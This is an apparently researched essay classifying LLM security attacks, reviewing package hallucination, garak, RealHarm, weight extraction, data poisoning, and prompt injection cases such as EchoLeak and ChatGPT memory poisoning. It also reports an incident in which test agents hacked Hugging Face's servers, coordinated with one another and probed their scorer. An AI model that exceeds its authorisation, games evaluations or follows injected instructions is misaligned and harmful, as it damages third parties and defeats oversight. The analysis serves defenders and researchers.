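One condition is temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token. Hallucination rates rose with temperature in every model that Spracklen and colleagues tested for this. At the highest setting, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 differed widely, and the open-source models produced more invented names than real ones. Another condition is how recent the subject is. In Python, all 16 models did worse on questions and packages that had become popular in the past year, which they were less likely to have seen in training.

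Some plausible explanations accounted for few of the invented names. Only 0.17% of the invented Python names were packages that had since disappeared from PyPI, and about 8.7% were real JavaScript packages that the model had offered for Python. Typing-style slips were also uncommon, since 13.4% of the names were within two characters of a real one, while almost half differed by six or more.

Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced a hallucination and ran each one ten more times. The same invented name came back every time in 43% of cases and never in 39%. An attacker can therefore find names that a model is likely to recommend again. But 81% of the names came from only one model, so most would reach only that model's users.

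#### Measurements from 2026

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the study with the same prompts and five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The models hallucinated between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of their package mentions. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model, had a rate of 4.8%, so it no longer stood apart from the commercial models. The five models had 104 invented names in common, and an attacker who registered one could reach users of several companies' models.

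Although the two studies share prompts, their methods differ, which makes the comparison with 2024 less exact. Spracklen and colleagues ignored import statements, the lines that load code into a program, because these name modules rather than packages, and the two names can differ. Churilov used import statements and tried to correct for the differences. In earlier versions of the paper, Churilov had counted many correct statements as errors. Fixing this and checking names against the live registries lowered every model's error rate by about a fifth. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so they may be in the newer models' training data.

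Other measurements vary much more. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) found almost no invented packages when six models answered 189 prompts from BigCodeBench, a set of realistic Python tasks. Its other prompts included requests to use libraries with made-up names. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 24.7% in Python across eight models, including small ones with 1.3 and 1.5 billion parameters. The rate would have been 32.3% if names from Python's standard library, which need no installation, had counted as hallucinations.

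A programmer therefore can't take one of these percentages as her own risk. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), which extends the work to Rust, notes that earlier studies agreed that hallucination rates depend on model, size and language. Even that pattern has exceptions, since Spracklen and colleagues found more hallucinations in JavaScript than in Python, while Churilov found the reverse for all five models.

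### Where the error becomes a vulnerability

An invented package name is a weakness once a model recommends it, but it is a vulnerability only if an adversary can use it. Four of Churilov's 104 names begin with "@ember/", a part of npm where only the organisation behind Ember, a web development tool, can register packages. A programmer who tries to install one gets an error, and a criminal gains nothing. If anyone can register the invented name, a criminal can publish malicious code under it for the programmer to install.

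The study becomes a security study at its second step, when the researcher finds a condition that an adversary can control. In this case, the condition is who owns the package name that the model invents. The adversary in Spracklen and colleagues' threat model runs the same model as the victim, collects names it invents and uploads malicious packages under those names, without altering the model or contacting the victim. The attack also depends on a user installing what the model recommends without checking it. The malicious package exploits a vulnerability that existed before anyone registered the name.

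There is some evidence that people use or register such names. Spracklen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a researcher published a package under a hallucinated name, and other people downloaded it and built it into their own software. Churilov checked 2,282 invented names about six months after the models produced them and found that 25 had been registered. At least one of the packages carried malware. Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 others, and some may belong to researchers or to defenders who wanted to stop attackers from registering the names. The models also recommended at least 23 names of packages that the registries had previously removed as malware.

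Churilov's list of names that all the models invented was accidentally public for most of that period. Someone claimed one of the 104 names on the list, while people claimed 24 of the 2,178 others. Publication therefore had no visible effect, but the test was too small to detect a rise from 1% to anything below about 10%.

### Mitigations, and what they cost

Looking up each package name in the registry before installing it fully handles the accidental case, because a missing package produces a warning. It doesn't stop the attack, as Spracklen and colleagues point out, because the lookup finds the name once an attacker has registered it.

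*Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes a check that also considers a package's metadata (its descriptive information). In 385 runs of coding models on local computers, the check flagged 179 of 823 package names. About half of the flagged names did not exist. The others were on PyPI, so a simple lookup would have accepted them. A flag means only that a package looks suspicious, and at least one flagged name appears to belong to a real Mozilla project.

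Spracklen and colleagues instead tried to prevent two of the open-source models, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and CodeLlama 7B, from inventing package names. Retrieval added statements about real packages to the prompt. In self-refinement, the model checked its own suggestions and generated new ones if it classified a package as invalid. Fine-tuning trained the model further on its earlier answers, with the invented packages removed.

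| Mitigation | DeepSeek, hallucination rate | CodeLlama, hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 26.3% |
| Retrieval | 12.2% | 13.4% |
| Self-refinement | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.7% | 10.3% |
| All three together | 2.4% | 9.3% |

Fine-tuning reduced invented packages the most, but it also made the models worse at writing code. On HumanEval, a standard test of whether code runs correctly, DeepSeek's score fell from 51.4% to 25.3% and CodeLlama's from 19.6% to 16.4%. A company would be unlikely to accept half as many working programs in exchange for fewer invented packages. Self-refinement did little to help CodeLlama, since the model tended to classify almost any package as valid.

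Retrieval also reduced the hallucination rate for Python from 24.7% to 11.5% in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*. Some methods that change how the model chooses its tokens had higher rates than no defence. The number of packages behind each rate varies widely, so small differences between methods may mean little.

Even a mitigation inside the model can depend on the package registry. Churilov describes a later method by Spracklen and colleagues that makes a model unlearn invented package names, using the registry to tell which names are real. Spracklen's group acknowledges that an attacker who registers a name in advance would reverse that signal. The model would then learn to treat the malicious package as valid. Testing for this requires considering how attackers might respond to each defence, which a researcher concerned only with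 accidents would have no reason to do.

### garak as a procedure

Spracklen and colleagues needed their own prompts, extraction rules and registry lists to study one failure mode. Derczynski and colleagues designed garak so that a tester could run many such experiments in the same way. They modelled it on Nmap, a program that sends packets to computers on a network and analyses the replies.

garak has four main components. A generator is anything that returns text when it receives text, such as a model, a company's chatbot or a short Python function. A probe is a set of prompts, sometimes thousands, that tries to bring out one type of failure. A detector examines the replies and decides whether the failure occurred. A buff changes the interaction between probe and generator, for example by paraphrasing the prompts, encoding them or altering the model's settings.

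To test for package hallucination with garak, a tester would connect the coding model as the generator and run the probe that asks for code. The detector would then look up the recommended packages in a registry such as PyPI. The tester could check whether the failure depends on the exact wording by using a buff that paraphrases each request. Finally, garak logs every prompt and reply, logs the failures separately, and writes a summary.

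*Importing Phantoms* (2025), a study of package hallucination by a group that includes three of garak's developers, shows how much a prompt can vary. Each prompt combines a task, a programming language and one of several standard openings. Some openings only ask for code, while others ask for five libraries or mention that the user is a woman.

garak turns the search for failures and their conditions into a procedure, but none of its components produces or tests a mitigation by itself. A company can add a defence and run the same probes again. Derczynski and colleagues expect the report to help decision-makers write a policy, without which, on their rule, there is no failure mode.

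#### Why its results are not a benchmark

A benchmark gives every model the same test so that people can compare the scores. Derczynski and colleagues reject using garak as a benchmark, partly because each tester chooses different probes and settings for a different application. They also think a benchmark requires testers to know in advance which failures to look for, while garak is meant to help find them.

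Their other objection is that fixed tests become outdated. Once a set of prompts is public, developers can train their models to handle those prompts, and the prompts may end up in the training data anyway. Scores then improve while the test becomes less representative of what users and attackers do. garak partly addresses this with a probe that writes new prompts in response to the model's replies, although attackers who know a defence can adapt more thoroughly.

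I think this objection is right that scores can't certify a model as secure, but it is too broad if it also rules out using them to compare models. Churilov reused old prompts and could therefore see that the gap between open and commercial models had closed among the models tested. Those prompts may have leaked into training data, which makes the low rates less certain but not worthless.

#### What garak misses

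In their 2024 paper, Derczynski and colleagues admit that LLM failures are an open-ended class, so no set of probes can cover them all, even for one model. A clean report from garak means only that its probes found nothing, and at the time all of those probes were in English.

Detectors are unreliable too. Some only look for particular words, such as "successfully jailbroken", and miss cases where a model complies without using them. Others are machine learning classifiers, and Derczynski and colleagues warn that a new model may produce text unlike the classifier's training data. Testers may therefore have to label examples from each model by hand to measure a detector's accuracy.

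If the package detector relies only on a PyPI lookup, it will stop flagging an invented name once a criminal registers it, because the lookup will then find a package. The registration also makes the recommendation dangerous.

garak also leaves out the software around the model, including code execution as well as access controls. In the package example, garak can find the bad recommendation but cannot tell whether the company's computers would install it automatically. Nor can it establish that Alice's assistant should never have had permission to open the price list.

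Published research has a similar gap. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers on the security of LLM agents from 2023 to 2025. About 66% dealt mainly with the agent's inputs, including prompt injection and jailbreaks, and only 4.7% with its actions, such as the misuse of tools. Work on attacks outnumbered work on defences by 3.9 to 1, so researchers have paid much less attention to mitigation than to finding failures. A single reviewer classified most of the papers, so the exact proportions are less certain.

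### Failures in real applications

Laboratory studies start from a failure that researchers already suspect, whereas *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) started from failures that had happened. The team, which works at Giskard, a company that makes software for testing AI, reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database, social media and news websites, and presented the resulting collection at the LLMSEC workshop.

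An incident qualified if it involved a text-based language model application and could harm the organisation that deployed it. It also needed credible evidence, and the exact conversation or a substantial part of it had to be public. Only 68 conversations met these conditions. For each one, Le Jeune and colleagues made a safe version by having GPT-4o rewrite the application's replies and then editing the result themselves.

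False or fabricated information was the most common problem, accounting for more than a third of the incidents. Replies that didn't fit the conversation made up about 10%, as did cases where a user actively disrupted the application, for instance by prompt injection. Le Jeune and colleagues attribute 76% of incidents to flaws in the model, 15% to intentional abuse and 9% to technical faults. Disruptions by users had medium or serious consequences more often than ill-fitting replies did.

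These proportions describe embarrassing public conversations better than they describe all failures, because an attacker who extracts a price list has no reason to post about it. The collection also includes only conversations between a person and the application, which would leave out many indirect injections, where the attacker's text arrives in a document. Because RealHarm has only 68 cases, Le Jeune and colleagues advise against using it as a quantitative benchmark.

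#### How many would guardrails have caught?

Le Jeune and colleagues ran the conversations through ten moderation systems, which companies use to block harmful text. They also gave three general-purpose models the RealHarm categories and asked them to do the same job. They tested each system on the 68 original conversations and the 68 safe versions.

| System | Originals flagged | Safe versions flagged |
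|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| Lakera | 38 | 33 |
| LangchainEval | 47 | 8 |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 61 | 5 |

The table shows counts because the published "false positive rates" are the share of each system's alarms that were false. LLM Guard caught the most among the ten moderation systems, but it also flagged more than half of the safe conversations. The general-purpose models did better, but they had an advantage because the categories in their instructions came from the same incidents, and GPT-4o had drafted the safe versions it was judging.

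The failures themselves help explain the weak results. A filter for hateful or violent language cannot detect a wrong delivery date for Bob's order without the company's records, or an unauthorised discount without the company's policy. Le Jeune and colleagues mention both problems and add that many systems check single messages, while some failures appear only over several turns.

### Does the definition need an attacker?

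About 85% of the incidents in RealHarm would fall outside LLM security if the field covered only failures caused by an adversary. LLMSEC uses that narrower definition but still accepted the paper. The workshop's decision doesn't make every false answer a security problem. Most of the excluded incidents look like failures of quality or safety, and their number alone is no reason to reclassify them as security failures.

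The cause can also be difficult to assign. In one RealHarm conversation, a user asks Tay, Microsoft's 2016 chatbot, whether the Holocaust happened, and Tay answers that it was made up. This user's plain question was not an attack, but Kumar and colleagues list Tay as an example of poisoning because other users' earlier messages had become part of its training. Whether an investigator finds an attacker depends on how far back they look for the conditions of the failure.

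Package hallucination supports the LLMSEC organisers' other wording, "usable by an adversary". This wording covers package names that a model invents without an adversary's help, but excludes those that no outsider can register. Researchers who follow it have to study ordinary errors before they know which ones an attacker could use. Spracklen and colleagues had to run the same prompts ten times, with no attacker involved, to learn that many invented names recur often enough to be worth registering.

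## What separates an attack on a model from an attack through a model?

A criminal can register a package name that a coding model invented and harm the programmers who install the package, without affecting the model. Other attackers target the model itself. They may try to copy its weights, the numbers it learned in training, or plant text in its training data to change how it behaves later. People call all of these attacks on LLMs, but they harm different victims, and different people can prevent them.

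### Four questions about an attack

Four questions help sort these cases: who attacks, what the attack harms, which security property it breaks, and who can fix the weakness. Suppose Bob's email gets Alice's assistant to send him the price list. Bob is an outsider, and his attack breaks the confidentiality of the company's data but leaves the model unchanged. The company can fix the weakness by removing the assistant's access to the price list or its ability to send mail without approval.

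Now suppose a rival developer sends the model millions of queries and works out some of its weights from the answers. This also breaks confidentiality, but the secret belongs to the model's developer, and Alice's company can't protect it by changing its assistant.

An attack on a model therefore targets the model's behaviour, weights or training data. An attack through a model uses the model's access or authority to reach something else, such as a user's files. The package attack fits the second definition only loosely. The criminal reaches the programmer's computer through the model's advice, but the programmer installs the package on her own authority, unless an agent installs it for her.

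Some attacks fit neither definition. In an attack with a model, a person uses a model as a tool against somebody else, for example to write malware. The attacker is the model's user and doesn't rely on anyone else's authority. In an attack by a model, AI agents break into a system or do similar harm without a human directing them.

| Class | Who attacks | What the attack harms | Property that usually breaks | Who can fix the weakness |
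|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a model | A customer, or someone who supplies training text | The model's behaviour, weights or training data | Confidentiality of the weights or data, integrity of the behaviour | Mostly the model's developer |
| Through a model | Someone without authority over the target | Data and systems that the model can reach | Confidentiality or integrity of those systems | Mostly the application's developer |
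| With a model | The model's user | A third party | Any of the three | The third party, and sometimes the model's provider |
| By a model | No human directs it | Whatever the agents can reach | Any of the three | Whoever trains and runs the agents, and the owner of the target |

#### Similar distinctions elsewhere

Other security researchers draw parts of this distinction. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), published by the security company NCC Group, describes a model as an asset to protect, a control that protects other things, and a potential attacker. It separates reaching a company's data through a model from poisoning the model's training data. But another of its scenarios lists the model's structure and the programs it can call together, since both are valuable things an attacker might reach.

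PortSwigger's *Web LLM attacks*, a tutorial from a company that makes tools for testing websites, comes closest to the idea of an attack through a model. It compares such attacks to server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests to a system the attacker cannot reach directly. But it classes training-data poisoning as a kind of indirect prompt injection, because in both cases the attacker's text arrives from an outside source. Yet poisoned training data can change a model for everyone who uses it, while an injected email affects only the applications that read it.

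In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) sort attacks on agents by the attacker's access. An external attacker can change only what the agent reads, a user-level attacker can write to it directly, and an internal attacker can reach its components. They include poisoned models but leave out some attacks on a model's internals, which they think are no worse when the model is part of an agent. A defender can use their scheme to see where an attack enters and a classification by target to see who it harms.

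*LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) separates threats to agents from the use of agents in cybersecurity, for attack or defence. This is close to separating attacks on and through a model from attacks with one. None of these works uses the four prepositions as a set, and they are used here as convenient labels, not established terms.

### Attacks on a model

#### Copying a layer through the interface

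Many companies keep their models' weights private but let customers query the models through an interface. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) that such an interface could reveal part of the model.

By its last step, an LLM has reduced the text it received to a list of h numbers, the hidden state g. It multiplies g by a matrix W, which has one row for each of the l tokens in its vocabulary. The result, W·g, is a list of l scores called logits, which the model converts into probabilities for the next token. In the LLaMA models, h is between 4,096 and 8,192, and l is 32,000.

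Because h is much smaller than l, the logits can vary in only h independent directions, however many prompts someone sends. An attacker who could see all the logits would send more than h random prompts, put the resulting logits in a table and count the independent directions. Rounding errors make a direct count unreliable, so Carlini and colleagues looked for a sharp drop in the table's singular values, which measure how much the logits vary in each direction. On the open model Pythia 1.4B, where h is 2,048, the method gave 2,047. The same calculation also recovers W, but multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix.

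Real interfaces did not show all the logits. They typically returned log-probabilities for the few most likely tokens, but also let customers add a bias to the logits of tokens they chose. This was enough. With an interface that returns five tokens, the attacker adds a large bias B to four of them, which brings them into the answer beside the model's own favourite, R. If y is a log-probability in the answer and z is the original logit, then for each of the four tokens i

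z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B.

The attacker then moves on to the next four tokens until the whole list is complete.

OpenAI gave Carlini and colleagues permission to try this on its models. They extracted the whole matrix of two older models, ada and babbage, for about $4 and $12, and learned that h was 1,024 and 2,048. They also found h for two versions of GPT-3.5 but agreed not to publish it. They did not extract the matrices of those two versions, but estimated that doing so would cost $2,000 and $8,000.

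In this case, any paying customer could be the attacker, and the attack compromised the confidentiality of the developer's weights. OpenAI and Google responded by changing their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. Defending against an attack on a model can therefore mean changing the software around it, though the developer still has to make the change.

The result is now mainly of historical interest. Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer, saw no obvious way to extend the method to the others, and knew of no immediate practical use for the recovered layer. But they showed that an attack researchers had previously used on small networks could recover exact information from a commercial LLM.

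#### Poisoning with 250 documents

Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can publish text there to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger phrase. Ordinary tests are likely to miss it because they don't contain the phrase.

Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so this assumption implied that they were harder to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the percentage of poisoned documents or on their number.

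They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

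Souly and colleagues measured the attack's success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output. Perplexity is higher for less predictable text, and a rise of 50 meant noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 at the end of training for every size of model, but with 100 the attack failed. The largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it.

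For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Under the old assumption of 0.1%, the attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same average length. One person could write 250 web pages, but would still have to get them into the developer's training data.

Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

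These experiments don't show that 250 documents would compromise a finished commercial product. After a model has learned from web text, developers train it further, partly to make it refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive this further training. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened when they continued training on clean text. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach, and a more complicated backdoor might take more documents.

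The poisoner harms the integrity of the model's behaviour and, in this experiment, also its availability, since a model that writes gibberish is useless. Only the model's developer can filter the training data or retrain the model. Alice's company could check the assistant's replies for gibberish but wouldn't know which phrase triggers it.

A backdoor could also set up an attack through the model. If the trigger made Alice's assistant send out files instead of gibberish, the attacker would first have changed the model and then used its access to those files. Souly and colleagues did not test harmful actions by agents, but they mention them as a subject for later work.

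### Attacks through a model

#### The confused deputy

Attacks through a program are much older than LLMs. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy described a compiler on a computer that many customers shared. A compiler is a program that translates other programs into machine code. This one had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Customers could name a file for its debugging output. One customer named the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

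The customer had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did. Nobody had altered the compiler or guessed a password. The compiler was a deputy acting for both the system's operators and the customer, and it used the operators' permission to carry out the customer's request.

Alice's assistant is in a similar position. It can read the price list because Alice can, and it also reads Bob's email. If it sends Bob the price list, it has used her permission to carry out his request. The assistant is easier to confuse than the compiler, though, because its prompt mixes instructions with data, whereas the compiler received the file name in a place reserved for file names.

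#### Indirect prompt injection

Kai Greshake and colleagues described this route in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and called it indirect prompt injection. Applications had begun to retrieve text from arbitrary places and call other programs. They argued that an attacker could therefore affect users remotely by putting instructions where an application would retrieve them. They demonstrated the attack on applications they had built and on real systems, including Microsoft's Bing Chat.

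The attack was presented as new, but its effects were classified using categories from computer security. This makes sense because the route through retrieved text was unfamiliar, but it led to familiar harms such as stolen data and unauthorised actions.

In a simple example from PortSwigger, a user asks an assistant to summarise his latest email, which contains an instruction to forward all his mail to someone else. The assistant creates a forwarding rule, which keeps working after the conversation ends. PortSwigger's main advice is to treat every program the model can call as if it were open to the public, and to have those programs check permissions themselves.

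An attack through a model can also come from its user. nccdavid considers a model that is allowed to read several customers' financial records, while each customer can see only their own. A customer who prompts the model into revealing someone else's records has attacked through it, without needing a document or an email.

#### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails, files and chats. Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, disclosed it in June 2025, and the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711. Unlike Bob's attack, exploiting EchoLeak did not require an assistant that could send email.

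The attacker first emails an employee. The email contains instructions for the model, but they are worded as if they were meant for the employee, which helped them get past Microsoft's filter for injected prompts. The employee doesn't have to open the email. Later, she asks Copilot a question about her work, and its retrieval step looks for relevant text. It may select the attacker's email along with internal documents, especially if the email covers many subjects she might ask about.

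The prompt now contains both confidential text and the attacker's instructions. The model follows the instructions, selects sensitive information and writes it into the web address of an image. Microsoft had designed Copilot to remove outside links from its answers, but Aim Labs found a way of writing links that Copilot did not remove.

When the answer appears, the employee's browser tries to load the image. Requesting the image's address also sends the information contained in that address. Microsoft allowed the browser to load images only from approved sites, so the researchers used an address at one of Microsoft's own services, which passed the request on to an outside server. The employee does not click on anything during the attack.

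That Microsoft service is a confused deputy of the kind Hardy described, and it contains no language model. EchoLeak thus depended on a new weakness, the model's tendency to follow instructions in an email, and on older weaknesses in how web pages load images. Blocking any one of these steps would have stopped this version of the attack. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft said that no customers were affected.

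#### Why Willison separates injection from jailbreaking

Simon Willison introduced the term "prompt injection" in 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. As people began using the term for jailbreaks too, he objected in a 2024 blog post, *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. In his account, prompt injection requires an application that joins a developer's trusted prompt to untrusted text, while jailbreaking is an attempt to get past the model's own safety filters. He regarded injection as an attack on applications rather than on models, which is the same division by target.

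He worried most that developers would underestimate injection. If they think the term means tricking a chatbot into saying something embarrassing, they may decide it doesn't matter to them. But an email that can make a model leak a customer's files is a problem even for a developer who doesn't care what the model says about explosives.

The distinction also bears on liability. A user who jailbreaks a model causes the misbehaviour deliberately and has probably broken the terms of service, whereas the user in an indirect injection is the victim and may only have asked a question. If EchoLeak had exposed a company's secrets, Microsoft could hardly have blamed an employee for using Copilot as intended. This argument is about fairness and does not describe the law.

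The distinction indicates where to start repairs. The model's developer can filter its output or train it to resist jailbreaks. An application's developer who worries about prompt injection can also control which text the model reads and what it may do afterwards, without waiting for better training.

Willison's definition differs from one based on authority. If a customer types instructions into a company's public chatbot to make it ignore the system prompt, this is prompt injection by Willison's definition because the application has joined trusted text to untrusted text. That is true even if the customer only wants the chatbot to write a poem. Whether it is also an attack through the model depends on what the customer is trying to reach.

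### Attacks with a model

In August 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. The agent followed its user's instructions, and any LLMs the organisations used themselves played no part in the attack.

The model's provider can close such a user's account or train the model to refuse. Neither remedy works against someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers, and refusals can also obstruct defenders. When Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, investigated a break-in in July 2026, it first sent the attack logs to commercial models. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face completed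 the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model.

### Cases that cross the boundaries

#### The false memory in ChatGPT

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a two-stage attack on the ChatGPT application for Mac computers. ChatGPT can store facts about its user in a feature called Memories and consult them in later conversations. When ChatGPT read a document or website containing the attacker's instructions, it saved them as a memory. From then on, the application sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server by loading an invisible image whose address contained the text.

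The attack resembles poisoning because it changed how ChatGPT behaved long after the user had closed the document. But it did not change the model's weights or affect other users. The application stored the memory and added it to each prompt. This was therefore an attack through a model, and it broke first the integrity of stored data and then the confidentiality of the user's conversations.

This case fits poorly into a classification by access. Kim and colleagues list memory poisoning under internal attackers, who can manipulate an agent's memory directly, but here an outsider achieved the same result with a document. The damage is also harder to repair because the false memory persists. Blocking the image would stop the leak, but a complete repair also has to remove the false memory and prevent untrusted text from creating another.

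#### A jailbreak that harms someone else

When Alice jailbreaks the assistant to get her fraudulent email, she attacks the model, because her target is its trained refusal. If she then uses the email to take a pensioner's savings, she also carries out an attack through the model. Qi and colleagues likewise distinguish breaking a model's safeguards from the harm that follows.

An attack on a model and an attack through a model can each happen without the other. Researchers often jailbreak models without harming anyone, and Alice could commit the fraud without a jailbreak by using an open model that never refuses. Treating the two acts separately avoids having to decide whether the developer or the pensioner is the victim of a jailbreak. It also explains why a stronger guardrail may do little to protect the pensioner if Alice can switch to another model.

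A jailbreak can also be an attack through a model, if the user wants the company's data rather than forbidden text. Someone who jailbreaks a bank's chatbot to see another customer's balance uses the same technique as Alice, but the bank could stop him by denying the chatbot access to other customers' accounts.

#### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company did not know which model the agents used, but supposed it was either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open one. By this account, it was an attack with a model, and Hugging Face referred to "the attacker" throughout the report.

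Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had been testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden code, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards to see what they could do. It had not asked them to attack Hugging Face, and the agents were supposed to work in isolation.

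METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack on Hugging Face together with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents given impossible tasks began to look for ways to cheat. According to the report, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

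The agents found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally published, then exploited previously unreported flaws. OpenAI says the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained limited private data. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimates in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

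OpenAI describes attempts to look up solutions as a main reason for the break-in, while METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They had already worked out how to compute the flags but believed the scorer would also check whether they had found them in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores. Both accounts depend on records that OpenAI supplied, and METR did not try to verify the claims in OpenAI's report.

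The agents targeted Hugging Face's servers and data, so this was not an attack on a model, and Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models it hosts. It also doesn't fit the definition of an attack through a model, because no outsider steered the agents. They had no legitimate authority over Hugging Face's systems for anyone to exploit, and gained access on their own.

The defining feature of an attack by a model is that no human directed it, and OpenAI describes the incident as evidence that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". The agents chose the target and worked out the method, whereas a computer worm carries out steps that its author wrote. The best argument for calling the incident an attack with a model is that people at OpenAI started the agents, gave them hacking tasks and reduced their safeguards. OpenAI may well be responsible for what happened,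 just as someone who releases a worm is responsible for the damage even if it spreads further than they intended, but it did not direct the attack.

This classification doesn't depend on whether the agents had intentions in the human sense. Some of them did produce reasoning that recognised the problem. One described attacking Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and weighed this against finding a solution. It is unclear whether Lin and colleagues' definition of security as resistance to intentional attacks covers the agents' behaviour. LLMSEC's definition covers it only if other agents can count as adversaries.

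An attack by a group of models may contain smaller attacks through its members. OpenAI found that agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed on. In one case, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and another posted "GO" with a deadline of six minutes. An agent that obeyed such a message would meet the definition of prompt injection, because no one had given the other agent authority to command it.

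The difference between a human attacker and a model mattered less to Hugging Face, which closed the flaws in its dataset processing and replaced the exposed credentials before it knew who was responsible. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise argues that familiar remedies, such as limited permissions and short-lived credentials, apply whoever the operator is. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* similarly recommends blocking forbidden actions whether they result from manipulation, error or misaligned goals.

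Hugging Face could repair its own servers, but OpenAI had to deal with the cause, because only OpenAI could change how it trained its models. OpenAI found that attempts to search for hidden files and probe the systems around a task had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had then reinforced them.

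## How much of it is adversarial machine learning?

Researchers were poisoning training data and copying models through their interfaces before anyone attacked an LLM. Both attacks belong to adversarial machine learning, a field best known for studying how a changed input can make a trained model give a wrong answer. If jailbreaks and prompt injections are new cases of this changed-input problem, LLM security has few problems of its own.

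### From spam filters to road signs

Some early work concerned spam filters. A simple filter gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in an email and blocks it if the total is too high. A spammer can lower the total by adding words that usually appear in legitimate email. Vassilev and colleagues credit Dalvi and colleagues, and Lowd and Meek, with showing in 2004 that attackers could mislead such filters. Other researchers later attacked the training stage of systems that learned to recognise computer worms (2006) and of spam filters (2008).

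Also in 2006, Barreno and colleagues published *Can machine learning be secure?* Nearly twenty years later, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Position* that the field had struggled to build robust defences, or even to fully understand why the weaknesses exist.

Research on these attacks grew quickly after 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues and Biggio and colleagues independently found an effective way to compute misleading inputs, which Szegedy's group called adversarial examples. The changes to an image could be too small for a person to notice. Later researchers made physical versions, including printed eyeglass frames that misled face recognition and black and white stickers that made a classifier misread road signs.

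### The classic problem

An attacker who wants an image classifier to make a mistake tries to find

max L(f(x + d), y), over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ e.

Here x is the original image, written as a list of pixel values, and y is its correct label, such as "stop sign". The attacker adds d, a list with a change for each pixel value, and the classifier f gives the altered image a score for each possible label. The loss L grows as these scores get further from the correct answer, so the attacker tries to maximize it. The norm ‖d‖ measures the size of the change, and e is the largest size allowed.

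One common norm measures the largest change to any single pixel value. Rando and colleagues give 8/255 as an example of a limit, which means that no value may change by more than 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

Without a limit, the attacker could replace the stop sign with a picture of a dog, and the classifier's output, "dog", would be correct. A small enough e ensures that y is still the correct label.

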